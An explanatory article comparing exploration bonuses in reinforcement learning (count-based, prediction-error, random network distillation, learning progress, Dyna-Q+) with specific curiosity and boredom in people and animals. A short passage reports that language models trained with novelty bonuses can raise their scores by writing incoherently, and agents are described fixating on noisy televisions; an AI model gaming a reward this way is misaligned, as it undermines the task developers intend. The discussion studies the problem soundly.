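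The agent had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting in the room farthest from it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also had a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. Agents with the bonus then learned drastically more slowly, whether they used Pathak's features or those of a fixed random network. After long training, some of them reached the goal consistently.

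The method had coped with noise over 40% of the image but failed with the television, probably because the agent controlled the television. Pathak's features leave out whatever is unrelated to the agent's actions, but a change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to represent it. The agent still can't predict what the new channel will show.

Count-based bonuses handle the coin better than the television. The coin has only two outcomes, so the bonus for each soon becomes small. Even a tiny screen of 100 black or white dots has $2^{100}$ possible patterns of static, about $10^{30}$, so the agent will in effect never see one twice. An exact count would give every frame the full bonus. A pseudo-count would do so only if the density model did not treat frames of static as similar.

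If an algorithm can estimate how much of its prediction error comes from chance, it can leave that part out of the bonus, so an agent would get no bonus for watching coin flips. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests this in a grid world with an action that fills about half of the agent's next view with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer places when this action was available, while an agent that estimated the randomness was almost unaffected.

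The agent at the television behaves rather like Berlyne's subjects in the dark room, who preferred the least predictable lights, but the agent does not need to be deprived of stimulation first.

### Predicting a random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the same group (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoided the coin problem by changing what the agent has to predict. The paper lists four causes of prediction error, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model.

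*Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. Burda and colleagues set the *target* network's parameters at random and never change them. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. The *predictor* network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations that the agent collects. The bonus is

$$\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target always gives the same output for the same observation. The predictor therefore has to match the target's responses to a coin showing heads and a coin showing tails, but never has to predict which will come up. As it learns both responses, the bonus fades. Static is harder to assess because each frame is a new observation. The bonus fades only if what the predictor has learned from earlier frames carries over to later ones.

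Burda and colleagues illustrated the idea with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error fell as the number of training images of the second digit rose, as a measure of novelty should.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that maximised only this bonus, with no access to the score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. With the score added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. The bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object, and it was largest when the agent first took hold of a torch.

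The random network distillation bonus is a prediction error, but it measures novelty. The forward model of Pathak and colleagues predicts what will happen next, whereas the random network's output is an arbitrary function of what the agent already sees, and knowing that output is of no use in itself.

Burda and colleagues compare their agent to Alice, an imagined player who attempts a difficult manoeuvre in a video game to reach a secret room she suspects is there. She might lose the game, but that matters little to her because she would mainly have to replay parts she already knows. The paper uses this example to argue that the agent's future bonuses should keep counting after a game ends, and agents trained that way found more rooms. But Alice has a particular room in mind before she sees it, whereas the agent has only an estimate of how much bonus usually follows from where it is.

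### Bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods date from 2018 or earlier, but the December 2025 edition of Murphy's survey still includes exploration bonuses and random network distillation. Much of the recent work addresses known faults. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the random-network method depends on a suitable choice of the initial random network, and that its bonus disappears once the predictor has adapted well enough. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution instead of fixing them, which is meant to make the bonus more consistent. Irreducible randomness, as in the coin example, also remains a concern. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should separate uncertainty that more data can remove from uncertainty that it can't,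 and should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

Researchers have also begun to use such bonuses to train language models. Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model for correct answers to math problems. The model may then settle into a few repetitive ways of reasoning and miss better ones. A novelty bonus is meant to prevent this, but it is not obvious what counts as novel reasoning.

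*Count Counts* (2025) estimates pseudo-counts for whole chains of reasoning using a Coin Flipping Network. The average of $n$ random choices between +1 and −1 tends towards zero as $n$ grows, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a network that learns to predict this average provides an estimate of the count. The paper reports more varied reasoning and better results on difficult benchmarks.

Other researchers measure how far a response is from earlier ones. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rejects plain counts because there are too many possible responses, and rejects Pathak's method and random network distillation because they need extra networks. It represents each response as a vector $\phi$ taken from inside the language model and uses an elliptical bonus. In its standard form this is $\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}$, where $\Lambda$ summarises the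 responses so far. The bonus is large when $\phi$ differs in direction from the vectors of earlier responses. If every response belonged to one of a fixed set of unrelated types, the formula would reduce to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the old count-based bonus. *ExTra* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the distance between vectors that represent sentences, which requires no additional training.

*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, rewards surprise by giving the model a larger bonus for a response to which it had assigned a low probability. Because this could encourage strange, low-quality text, its designers capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. If the task reward is 1 and the cap is a quarter of it, the bonus can't exceed 0.25. The model finds out nothing about the world by choosing an unlikely word, so this bonus is further from a wish to know something than the maze agent's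 is.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise its score on word-by-word measures of novelty by writing incoherently. This is a version of the noisy TV problem in which the model produces the noise itself. The survey considers measures over whole chains of reasoning more meaningful, but leaves open whether they reliably capture novelty that matters. It also suggests that a model's confidence may be a better guide to when it should explore.

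### An unfamiliar flag

Specific curiosity depends on uncertainty, meaning how much is left to find out about a thing. New things are often poorly understood, so novelty is a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty in an unexplored maze, but either can change without the other.

Suppose a woman sees a flag outside a building and doesn't know which country it belongs to. She thinks four countries are equally likely, so she has 2 bits of uncertainty. When she passes the flag again the next day, it is less novel, but she is just as uncertain. If she wanted to know the answer the first time, seeing the flag again gives her no reason to stop wanting to know. That evening a friend tells her the answer, which reduces her uncertainty to zero without making the flag any more familiar.

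An agent in her place would receive a count-based bonus of 1 on the first day and 0.71 on the second. A forward model would learn to expect the flag outside the building, so its error would also fall. The error of a predictor trained to match a random network would fall too. All three bonuses decline even when nobody has answered the question, and the friend's answer doesn't lower any of them unless the model can connect it with the sight of the flag.

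A thing can be novel without raising any question. If someone paints a familiar corridor a shade the agent has never seen, the agent may receive a bonus for looking at it, though there may be nothing about the paint that anyone would want to find out. A coin toss can be uncertain without being novel, since the thousandth toss of a familiar coin is as uncertain as the first.

### Bonuses that arrive too late

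The flag suggests that bonuses reward the wrong quantity for specific curiosity. Ady and colleagues add that the bonuses also come at the wrong time. An agent can receive a bonus for a situation only after observing it, and by then the situation is no longer new. The learning algorithm attaches the bonus to a place the agent already knows, which encourages the agent to linger near the unknown instead of going into it. Ady and colleagues, following Shyam and colleagues, call this approach *reactive*.

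This objection is strongest where the agent learns the value of each situation separately. A neural network that estimates values can carry them over between situations, so if new doorways have led to bonuses before, the agent may head for a doorway it has never used. Strehl and Littman's algorithm also includes the bonus when it plans an action, before the agent has taken it. Ady and colleagues cite Yasui's finding that agents explore much more effectively when the designer adds the bonus to the estimated value instead of the reward. Planning towards unseen situations directs the agent even more towards what it has not yet encountered. Even so, an agent that expects a bonus behind a doorway predicts only the size of the bonus, and has no prediction of what is there to compare with what it finds.

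Bonuses can also run out before the agent has finished exploring. Where a maze forks into two long corridors, an agent might go halfway down the left one many times, until the bonus there has almost gone, and then find fresh bonuses on the right. The unexplored half of the left corridor would still give large bonuses, but the way to it now gives almost none, so the agent may never go back. Ecoffet and colleagues named this *detachment*. It is a serious problem for a designer who wants the agent to cover the whole maze, but less serious for specific curiosity, which Ady and colleagues say doesn't aim to cover everything. A person who wants to know what is at the end of the left corridor doesn't need rewards along the way.

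Ady and colleagues' deepest objection is about repetition. Learning by trial and error needs situations that recur. A rat that finds chocolate when it presses a lever with the light on can use that experience the next time the light comes on. Repeated visits also help an agent explore, because they keep it near places it has yet to enter and let it check whether an action has the same result every time. But a reader who learns who committed the murder can't go back to not knowing it to learn how rewarding the discovery was. Even a person who steps on a creaking floorboard again and again is in a new situation after each step, because she knows more than before.

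Ady and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could still help an agent learn which recurring features of the world, such as a shelf labelled "Mysteries", tend to lead to questions. They argue that the value of an answer depends on what the agent already knows, whereas most bonuses are tied to places. A bonus that fades with visits also gives the agent no reason to check whether a familiar place has changed, although some designers use a bonus that grows with the time since the last visit.

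### Paying for the error or for its removal

Prediction error arguably resembles specific curiosity more than a visit count does. Loewenstein included violated expectations among the triggers of curiosity, and Berlyne counted surprise among the things that make a stimulus worth exploring. An observation that differs from the forward model's prediction is the kind of event that might well make a person curious.

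A person who hears a floorboard creak is surprised, then becomes curious and wants an explanation. The agent instead receives its bonus at the moment of surprise. The algorithm then trains the model on the surprising event, which reduces the model's error, but the agent gets no reward for the improvement and a smaller bonus the next time. In the table above, the agent's bonus for the puzzle shrinks with every visit that improves its understanding, while the coin stays attractive because the model never gets better at predicting it.

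A prediction-error bonus can discourage an agent from reading a sign that describes a room it has yet to enter. Suppose the agent's forward model can use the description, and its prediction error on entering the room would be 0.2 if it had read the sign and 1 if it had not. Unless the sign is surprising enough to earn a bonus of more than 0.8, the agent earns a larger total bonus by walking past it. Someone curious about the room would read the sign at once, and might then not need to enter.

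Defenders of these bonuses can reply that the agent learns anyway. In an environment with little randomness, an agent that goes wherever its model is wrong collects the experience that corrects the model, and each bonus fades as the model improves. Over a long training run, such an agent may learn as much as one that valued knowledge. This is a good reason to use the bonuses, and results in mazes and games support it. These results show that the agent's exploration tends to produce knowledge, but diversive exploration can do that too, so they don't show that the agent is looking for any particular piece of knowledge.

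Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to pay for the removal of error instead. Bellemare and colleagues write this *learning progress* as

$$e_n - e_{n+1}$$

where $e_n$ is the error before a new observation and $e_{n+1}$ the error after it. The puzzle would then pay 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the coin would pay nothing from the start, provided the model already predicted 0.5. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues, in the paper on random networks, still thought such methods too expensive to scale up easily.

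An agent rewarded for learning progress no longer has a reason to walk past the sign, if the measure of progress includes the model's errors about rooms the agent has yet to enter. This is closer to specific curiosity, because the agent gains from finding things out. But the agent would still accept a substitute for what it set out to learn. Reducing its error about the locked door by 0.5 earns the same reward as reducing its error about the wallpaper by 0.5, so an agent that has just found the door would leave it for the wallpaper if the wallpaper were quicker to learn.

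## Checking whether a novelty-seeking agent is bored

An agent that turns from a locked door to the wallpaper because the wallpaper is quicker to learn will take stimulation from any source. This fits half of Berlyne's description of diversive exploration. The other half is the motive, which is that the animal is typically short of stimulation. Motive is even more central to Day's term "diversive curiosity", which he used for the state that monotony brings on. To find out whether a bonus-driven agent has this motive, we need to know what boredom does in people and then look for something in the agent that does the same.

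### What boredom does in people

The evidence on whether boredom raises or lowers physical arousal is mixed. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022), in *Same Same but Different*, note that boredom raised the skin's electrical conductance, a common measure of arousal, in one study and lowered it in another. They suggest that the arousal may come from whatever caused the boredom, or from the person's response to it. For example, a student may be drowsy in an early lecture, then become more alert as she forces herself to listen because the topic will be in the exam. They therefore leave arousal out of their definition. They describe boredom as a state in which people are not making adequate use of their abilities, and they think its function is to make people explore.

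Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, proposed that boredom arises when an activity yields too little useful information. They tested this with a game in which 25 Princeton students used a slider to predict the next number, from 0 to 100, that a virtual machine would produce. The students earned more points the closer they came. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that players could learn. In two other versions, players had nothing to learn, because the numbers were either completely random or shown on the screen before each guess. The players regularly rated how bored they were.

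The students found the version with the answers on the screen the most boring, the random version less boring, and the learnable version the least boring. A prediction-error bonus would instead be highest for the random version, which is the hardest to predict. The students' improvement was a better guide to their boredom. The less their predictions improved during a game, the more bored they tended to be. But Geana and colleagues calculated this after averaging the ratings of games with similar amounts of improvement, which usually makes a relationship look tighter than it is from game to game. Improvement also can't explain why random numbers were less boring than answers on the screen, since neither taught the students anything. Some students may have hoped to find a pattern in the random numbers.

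In a second experiment, 20 students could quit a game at any time and start another, and part of their pay depended on their points. The version with the answers on the screen guaranteed a perfect score, but students gave up points by leaving it. Nobody played all 100 rounds of any game, and most stayed significantly longer in the learnable games. Geana and colleagues acknowledge that switching games might have had a practical use, because players who saw more games could learn to recognise the random ones sooner.

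The third experiment showed that boredom also depends on what people could be doing instead. Forty students played the same gambling game for about 20 minutes, knowing what their next task would be. Those who expected an entertaining video found the game more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The more bored they were, the more often they tried the less familiar of two options, but only in games where they had several choices left to make. Each group had only about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result fits theories that treat boredom as a sign of *opportunity cost*, the value of the alternatives a person gives up by carrying on. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, use the same idea to explain both boredom and mental fatigue.

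*Boredom and curiosity*, a review by Seiler and Dan (2024), compares boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. A hungry person will eat almost anything, while someone with an appetite wants a particular dish. Similarly, boredom pushes people away from a dull situation without sending them anywhere in particular, whereas curiosity draws them towards something that can fill a gap in their knowledge. In studies the review cites, bored people chose to look at disturbing pictures and even gave themselves electric shocks. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) reports three more recent experiments in which bored people were more likely to choose something novel, even if it was unpleasant. Wolff and colleagues describe work by Bench and Lench in which people bored by something pleasant were drawn to unpleasant things, and people bored by something unpleasant preferred pleasant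 ones.

Seiler and Dan also explain why noise can be boring. Static is unpredictable, so it carries a lot of information in the mathematical sense, but a viewer who can't interpret it gets very little. On this view, static bores people for the same reason a blank wall does.

Westgate (2019) argues that boredom signals a lack of attention or meaning, rather than mainly a lack of information. On this view, a bored person is unable or unwilling to engage with a meaningful activity. A clerk who learns something from every form she processes could still be bored if the forms seemed pointless to her. If Westgate is right, an agent would need more than a measure of stimulation to be bored, and it is unclear what would count as meaningful to it.

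### What a bored agent would need

Leaving meaning aside, the other accounts suggest three requirements. The agent needs a variable that tracks how much stimulation it has had recently, a level that counts as enough, and a drive that grows as stimulation falls below that level and fades as the agent makes up the shortfall. A running average could serve as the first:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, s_t$$

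Here $s_t$ is the stimulation at step $t$, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly earlier stimulation stops counting. If $x^*$ is the level that counts as enough, the drive is

$$d_t = \max(0,\; x^* - x_t)$$

The designer could then reward the agent for any fall in the drive, $d_t - d_{t+1}$. Researchers call such a motive *homeostatic* because satisfying it returns the system to balance, as eating does for a hungry animal.

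Suppose $x^*$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and a new room provides a stimulation of 1. After a dull hour the agent's average is 0.1, so its drive is 0.4. Entering the room raises the average to 0.28 and reduces the drive to 0.22, for a reward of 0.18. After a busy hour the average might be 0.7, in which case the drive is already zero and the agent gets no reward for entering the same room.

The reward has to be negative when the drive grows. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward by repeatedly sitting in an empty room until it was bored and then relieving its boredom. With the penalty, the rewards for going from contentment to boredom and back sum to zero, or slightly less if later rewards are discounted.

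The agent must also be able to observe its own drive. If it observed only the room, it would have to give the room the same value in the dull hour and the busy one, and could not learn to seek out new rooms only when bored.

The designer must also decide what counts as stimulation. Berlyne's dark-room subjects, who preferred unpredictable lights, suggest using novelty or surprise, but an agent built that way could relieve its boredom by watching static. Geana and colleagues' results suggest using learning progress, which static doesn't provide. Their third experiment suggests raising the level that counts as enough when something better is available. If too much stimulation is also a problem, the drive could measure distance from $x^*$ in either direction. An overstimulated agent would then avoid new rooms, somewhat like the rats that preferred familiar lighting after an injection of methamphetamine.

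### Standard bonuses and the dull hour

A room the agent has never seen earns the full count-based bonus, whether the agent spent the last hour walking back and forth along one corridor or discovering twenty other rooms. The formula has no term for recent stimulation and no level of it that counts as enough, so the agent's interest in new rooms doesn't grow during the dull hour or fade during the busy one.

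Even so, the bonus for the corridor shrinks with every pass, so the agent eventually leaves for somewhere that offers a higher reward. This looks like boredom, and it resembles the opportunity-cost view because the agent compares what it has with what it could have. But it is closer to tiring of one dish than to being hungry, because the bonus for the corridor falls without raising the bonus for anywhere else.

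During a busy hour, an agent with a prediction-error bonus may learn things that help it predict the next new room, so it gets a smaller bonus for the room than it would have after a dull hour. Boredom would produce a difference in the same direction, but this one comes from learning. An hour in the corridor would not bring the bonus for the room back up, whereas a person who has had plenty of excitement will be bored again after enough monotony.

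Under Berlyne's definition, diversive exploration *typically* occurs when there is too little stimulation, so an agent could explore diversively without being bored. Day's sense of diversive curiosity is stricter, and standard novelty bonuses don't meet it. They fit the later questionnaires better, which use "diversive curiosity" to mean a broad interest in unfamiliar things. The clearest way to show the difference in behaviour would be to compare an agent's choices after monotony with its choices after variety.

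### Schmidhuber's "bored" controller

Some designers have tried to build something closer to boredom. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* and *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, both from 1991, Schmidhuber described a *controller* that chooses actions and receives a bonus based on a world model's prediction errors. As the bonus for one situation fades, the controller gets "bored" with it (the quotation marks are Schmidhuber's) and turns to parts of the world that the model can't yet predict.

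The agent's counterpart to boredom is that its reward for one situation fades, much as a person tires of lentils. The controller stops earning reward for what the model has mastered, but spending a long time in mastered situations doesn't increase its reward for an unfamiliar one. In a world without randomness, the reward for a mastered situation would also never recover unless the model forgot something or the world changed, whereas a bored person may happily return to the same film a year later.

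Schmidhuber anticipated the noisy TV problem, so his second design adds a module that estimates how reliable the model's predictions are. The design rewards the controller for changes in that reliability, which is a form of learning progress. This matches Geana and colleagues' finding that people prefer a game they can learn. The match is expected, since their study took its measure of useful information from Schmidhuber's theory.

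Schmidhuber tested the second design in an artificial world with 100 states, some of which reacted randomly and others predictably. The model's error in predicting the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the controller explored at random, because the controller soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them. This is good evidence that rewarding learning progress makes exploration efficient. The experiment doesn't show whether the controller was bored, because he did not vary how much stimulation it had received beforehand.

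### An agent that returns to neglected actions

In 1990 the computer scientist Sutton introduced Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model of the world while acting in it and use the model to plan. Between real steps, the agent practises on imagined ones. A later variant called Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the imagined rewards,

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $r$ is the reward the model predicts for an action, $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that place, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. With $\kappa = 0.01$, an action that the agent hasn't tried for 100 steps gains a bonus of 0.1, and one it hasn't tried for 10,000 steps gains 1. The bonus returns to zero when the agent tries the action.

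The standard demonstration uses a maze that changes partway through. Weatherwax repeated one version, in which a shortcut opens at the 3,000th step. An agent without the bonus still models the wall as solid and has little reason to check. The Dyna-Q+ agent, which has the bonus, keeps returning to actions it hasn't tried recently, and it earned more reward in total. Course solutions from Harvey Mudd College discuss why Dyna-Q+ also did better in such experiments before the maze changed. The bonus evidently helps with ordinary exploration too.

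Of the designs here, this one most obviously resembles a drive, because the bonus grows with neglect and disappears once the agent acts on it. The longer an agent was stuck in a loop, the more attractive everything outside the loop would become, much as it does for a bored person in a monotonous job.

But $\tau$ measures how long the agent has neglected one action, not how little stimulation it has had. Suppose two agents have both left a certain door unopened for 10,000 steps, and one has been walking in circles while the other has been exploring a new wing of the building. Both get a bonus of 1 for the door. The second agent's exploring doesn't reduce that bonus, because only opening the door does. In people, by contrast, an exciting film can relieve boredom that began at work.

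The usual justification for the bonus is also doubt about the agent's model rather than boredom. *Dyna-Q+*, an online textbook chapter, explains that the model may no longer be accurate because the world may have changed since the agent last checked. Dayan and Sejnowski make the same link more formally in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, where they derive exploration bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty. They compared their method with Sutton's in mazes with moveable barriers. Someone who tries a neglected door to see whether it is still locked has a particular question, so on this reading Dyna-Q+ is closer to specific curiosity than to boredom. It doesn't fully match specific curiosity, though, since the bonus rises at the same rate for every neglected action, even trying a door that could not possibly have changed.

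### An agent rewarded for getting bored

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) made boredom part of the algorithm in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*. They illustrate it with a child who throws a ball for a dog. The dog tries to guess where the ball will go, and once it can guess well, the game gets dull and the child has to find new throws.

In the algorithm, the thrower is a policy with a forward model $P$, which predicts the next situation $s'$ from the present situation $s$ and the chosen action $a$. The catcher is a second model, $Q$, which predicts the next situation without being told the action, so it has to learn what the agent usually does. The gap between the two predictions is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

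$$D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,P(s' \mid a, s)\;\|\;Q(s' \mid s)\,\big]$$

Yu and colleagues equate boredom with training $Q$ to close this gap. The agent's reward is how much the training narrows the gap, $D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$.

Suppose an agent at a junction goes left nine times out of ten, and each direction always leads to the same place. If $Q$ has learned these odds, the gap is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits, when the agent goes left, and $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.32 bits, when it goes right. If training after a right turn raises $Q$'s estimate of that outcome from 0.1 to 0.2, the gap falls to 2.32 bits and the agent earns 1. If training after a left turn raises $Q$'s estimate from 0.9 to 0.92, the agent earns only about 0.03, so it has a reason to vary what it does.

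Yu and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated landscape without randomness, where one region pulled the agent in and others pushed it away. The agent explored for 30,000 steps with no reward from the environment. Its forward model then trained on the collected experience for another 30,000 steps. They ran each version of the agent 128 times and measured the forward model's error on situations sampled evenly from the whole landscape.

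| Version | What it maximised | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom agent | Progress in closing the gap between $P$ and $Q$ | 1.24% |
| Learning-progress agent | Improvement in its forward model | 1.29% |
| Borrowed rewards | Rewards the boredom agent had earned at the same time step | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | Random numbers averaging zero | 1.63% |
| Random walk | Nothing | 22.15% |

The boredom agent did better than the learning-progress agent by a very small but statistically reliable margin. Both covered the landscape about equally well. The agent with borrowed rewards did almost as well, although its rewards had no connection with its own actions, and even random rewards gave an error far below the random walk's. Most of the improvement over the random walk therefore can't be due to boredom. The borrowed-rewards agent also lacked the component that estimates long-term value, so its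 slightly worse result may have nothing to do with boredom either.

A more basic difference from boredom in people is that a bored person acts to escape boredom, while this agent seeks out whatever it will get bored with fastest. Yu and colleagues describe the agent as planning to visit places where it learns faster, "i.e., the agent gets bored quicker", and treat this as its reward. They call the training of $Q$ homeostatic because it leads towards a state in which nothing is surprising, and the search for new outcomes *heterostatic* because it pushes the agent out of that state. But $Q$ records how familiar the outcomes in each situation are, not how much stimulation the agent has had recently, so the agent has no general lack of stimulation that any lively situation would relieve.

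### Whether boredom has to be felt

A defender of these agents might reply that nobody expects a program to feel listless, and that what matters is boredom's function. Wolff and colleagues' definition gives this reply some support. It explains boredom by a mechanism and its function, and is meant to be independent of arousal and of how people behave when bored. On such a view, a state with the right causes and effects could count as boredom even if it involved no feeling.

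This reply is reasonable, but the standard bonuses still fail the requirements above. Those requirements are that recent monotony makes the agent want stimulation more and that stimulation from any source makes it want it less, and neither refers to feelings. Count-based and prediction-error bonuses fail because of what they compute, and a designer could correct this by adding a running average and a set level, without taking any view on consciousness.

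The defender could instead define boredom more loosely, as anything that makes an agent leave what it has mastered, but this definition wouldn't distinguish being bored from being finished. Schmidhuber's controller and Yu and colleagues' agent would both qualify as bored, but so would a plumber who leaves a house once she has fixed a dripping tap. She leaves because the job is done, and a day of easy repairs needn't make her any keener on the next one.

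Others will object that boredom has to be unpleasant. Seiler and Dan think that boredom and curiosity have much the same function and differ mostly in how they feel. They argue that nobody can be bored and curious at the same moment, because one feels bad and the other good. The argument is weak if Berlyne and Loewenstein were right that curiosity can be unpleasant too. Seiler and Dan's comparison with hunger also gives a way to tell the two apart without relying on feelings, by checking whether the agent will accept a substitute for what it is seeking.

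In the design with a set level, the penalty for a growing drive would influence the agent's choices much as discomfort influences a person's. None of the experiments on boredom or on bonus-driven agents was designed to test whether the agent would experience that penalty as discomfort.

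## Behavioural tests and what they have shown

Experimenters have to infer whether an animal or a program wants an answer by changing what is available to it and watching what it does next. Each of the four questions that separate specific from diversive curiosity leads to a test of this kind.

Suppose a person, a monkey or a simulated robot bumps into a closed box and hears something rattle inside. The experimenter could offer the subject a new object unrelated to the rattle (*substitution*), reveal the contents in some other way (*answer by another route*), let the subject shake the box many times without opening it (*repeat exposure*), or vary how dull the previous hour was (*monotony*).

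### Substitution

In this test, the subject hears the rattle and then chooses between opening the box and playing with a second object, which should be just as new and lively. A subject who is curious about the rattle should open the box, while one who only wants something to do should be happy with either.

Some subjects may simply like boxes, which would produce the same result as curiosity. The experimenter can check for this by giving the same choice to subjects who never heard the rattle. If they choose the box just as often, the rattle made no difference. The two options are also hard to make equally novel, because the subject has already spent some time with the box.

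The blurred-picture experiments were a version of this test, and their results fit specific curiosity. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* describes another version, a study of 11-month-old infants by Stahl and Feigenson. The infants watched an object do something impossible, such as vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another some distance away, or something similar but ordinary. They could then play with that object or with new ones. Infants explored the object more after an impossible event, and the type of impossible event seemed to influence how they explored it.

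Novelty alone poorly explains why the infants returned to the object that had surprised them, since the other objects were newer. Their return is weaker evidence that they had a question. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that researchers still dispute why infants look longer at impossible events, and whether they are trying to explain the event or have only noticed something surprising. A prediction-error bonus could also send an agent back to an object that had surprised it, but it would be harder for such a bonus to explain why the infants' exploration suited the event they had seen.

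Some of the clearest evidence about bonus-driven agents is mathematical. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. *Play* keeps the display producing digits and colours in response to button presses, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent already knows the odds of what the display will show, so it has nothing to learn from watching it.

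Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising a count-based bonus over any fixed period of at least 64 steps chooses play. The machine has four possible readings, and the bonus for each is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen that reading before. After inspection, nearly every reading is the same blank, so the agent collects at most about 20 in 100 steps. In play mode, about half the readings are blank, but the agent can divide the rest between two other readings and collect about 30. An agent that maximises surprisal also chooses play, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection, either over a fixed period or with such a discount.

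These proofs concern perfectly optimised agents in one invented machine, so they don't show what a trained agent would do. A person might also give up one dull fact for a display that never goes blank, since the choice is permanent. But trained agents have shown a similar weakness. In Burda and colleagues' maze, a television slowed them down. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent using random network distillation could watch a noisy television at any time, and its bonus was highest when it did.

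### Answer by another route

In one test, the experimenter shows the subject an X-ray of a rattling box, then watches whether the subject still tries to open it. The subject should stop if they only wanted to know what was rattling, but if they wanted amusement, they should carry on for as long as the box seems entertaining.

A curious subject may carry on after seeing the X-ray, because they don't trust it or want to see for themselves, while a bored one may stop because the X-ray was amusing enough. Showing some subjects an X-ray of a different box would help identify bored subjects who stop for this reason, because it would be equally amusing but wouldn't answer the question.

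A test of specific curiosity should offer information that has no practical use to the agent. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes a test in which macaques could look into four tubes for food. In some trials they already knew which tube held it, and in others they didn't. A macaque that looked only when it didn't know would be seeking missing information, but perhaps only to get the food.

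Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, showed two monkeys a cue that signalled a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of a reward. Three white placeholders then appeared, one of which hid a second cue that showed whether the reward was coming. The monkeys could uncover a placeholder by looking at it for 300 milliseconds. Any reward came 3.3 seconds after the search period began, no matter where they looked, so searching could not earn it or bring it sooner.

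A monkey that only wanted to resolve uncertainty would search only after the 50% cue, while one that only liked seeing signs of a reward would search most after the 100% cue. Both monkeys searched most vigorously after the 50% cue, less after the 100% cue and least after the 0% cue, which suggests that they had both motives. They skipped the search only slightly more often when the reward was certain. The keener monkey skipped it in 12.0% of trials after the 100% cue and 8.6% after the 50% cue, and the other in 63.0% and 56.5%.

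Daddaoua and colleagues considered whether the monkeys were double-checking the 100% cue. This is unlikely, because the 0% cue was just as reliable and the monkeys searched much less after it. They also licked in anticipation of the reward whether or not they had found the second cue. They seem to have liked looking at a cue that signalled reward. Experimenters should therefore choose answers that subjects neither hope for nor dread.

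*Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, a similarly designed study of two monkeys, also found that both the chance of a reward and uncertainty about it affected how the monkeys looked for information. According to *A neural network for information seeking*, monkeys gaze at objects associated with an uncertain reward while they wait for information about it.

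Monkeys and people will give up rewards or accept risks for information with no obvious use. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which monkeys gave up juice to learn about future rewards, and another in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. These choices show that the subjects valued the information, but not which kind of curiosity was responsible. An agent with a large enough weight on its novelty bonus will also give up a guaranteed reward to take an unfamiliar path.

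*Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* reports a stricter definition of curiosity in animals. The animal must be willing to give up a reward for information, gain no immediate benefit from the information, and seek it more eagerly when there is more to find out. A count-based agent could meet the first two conditions but not reliably the third, because its bonus depends only on how often it has visited a state.

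In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, capuchins could place objects on a machine to find out which ones activated it. They did this when it got them food, but stopped when it brought no immediate food, even though the result would have helped them in the next trial. Perhaps they were not curious about how the machine worked, or had learned to treat it only as a source of food.

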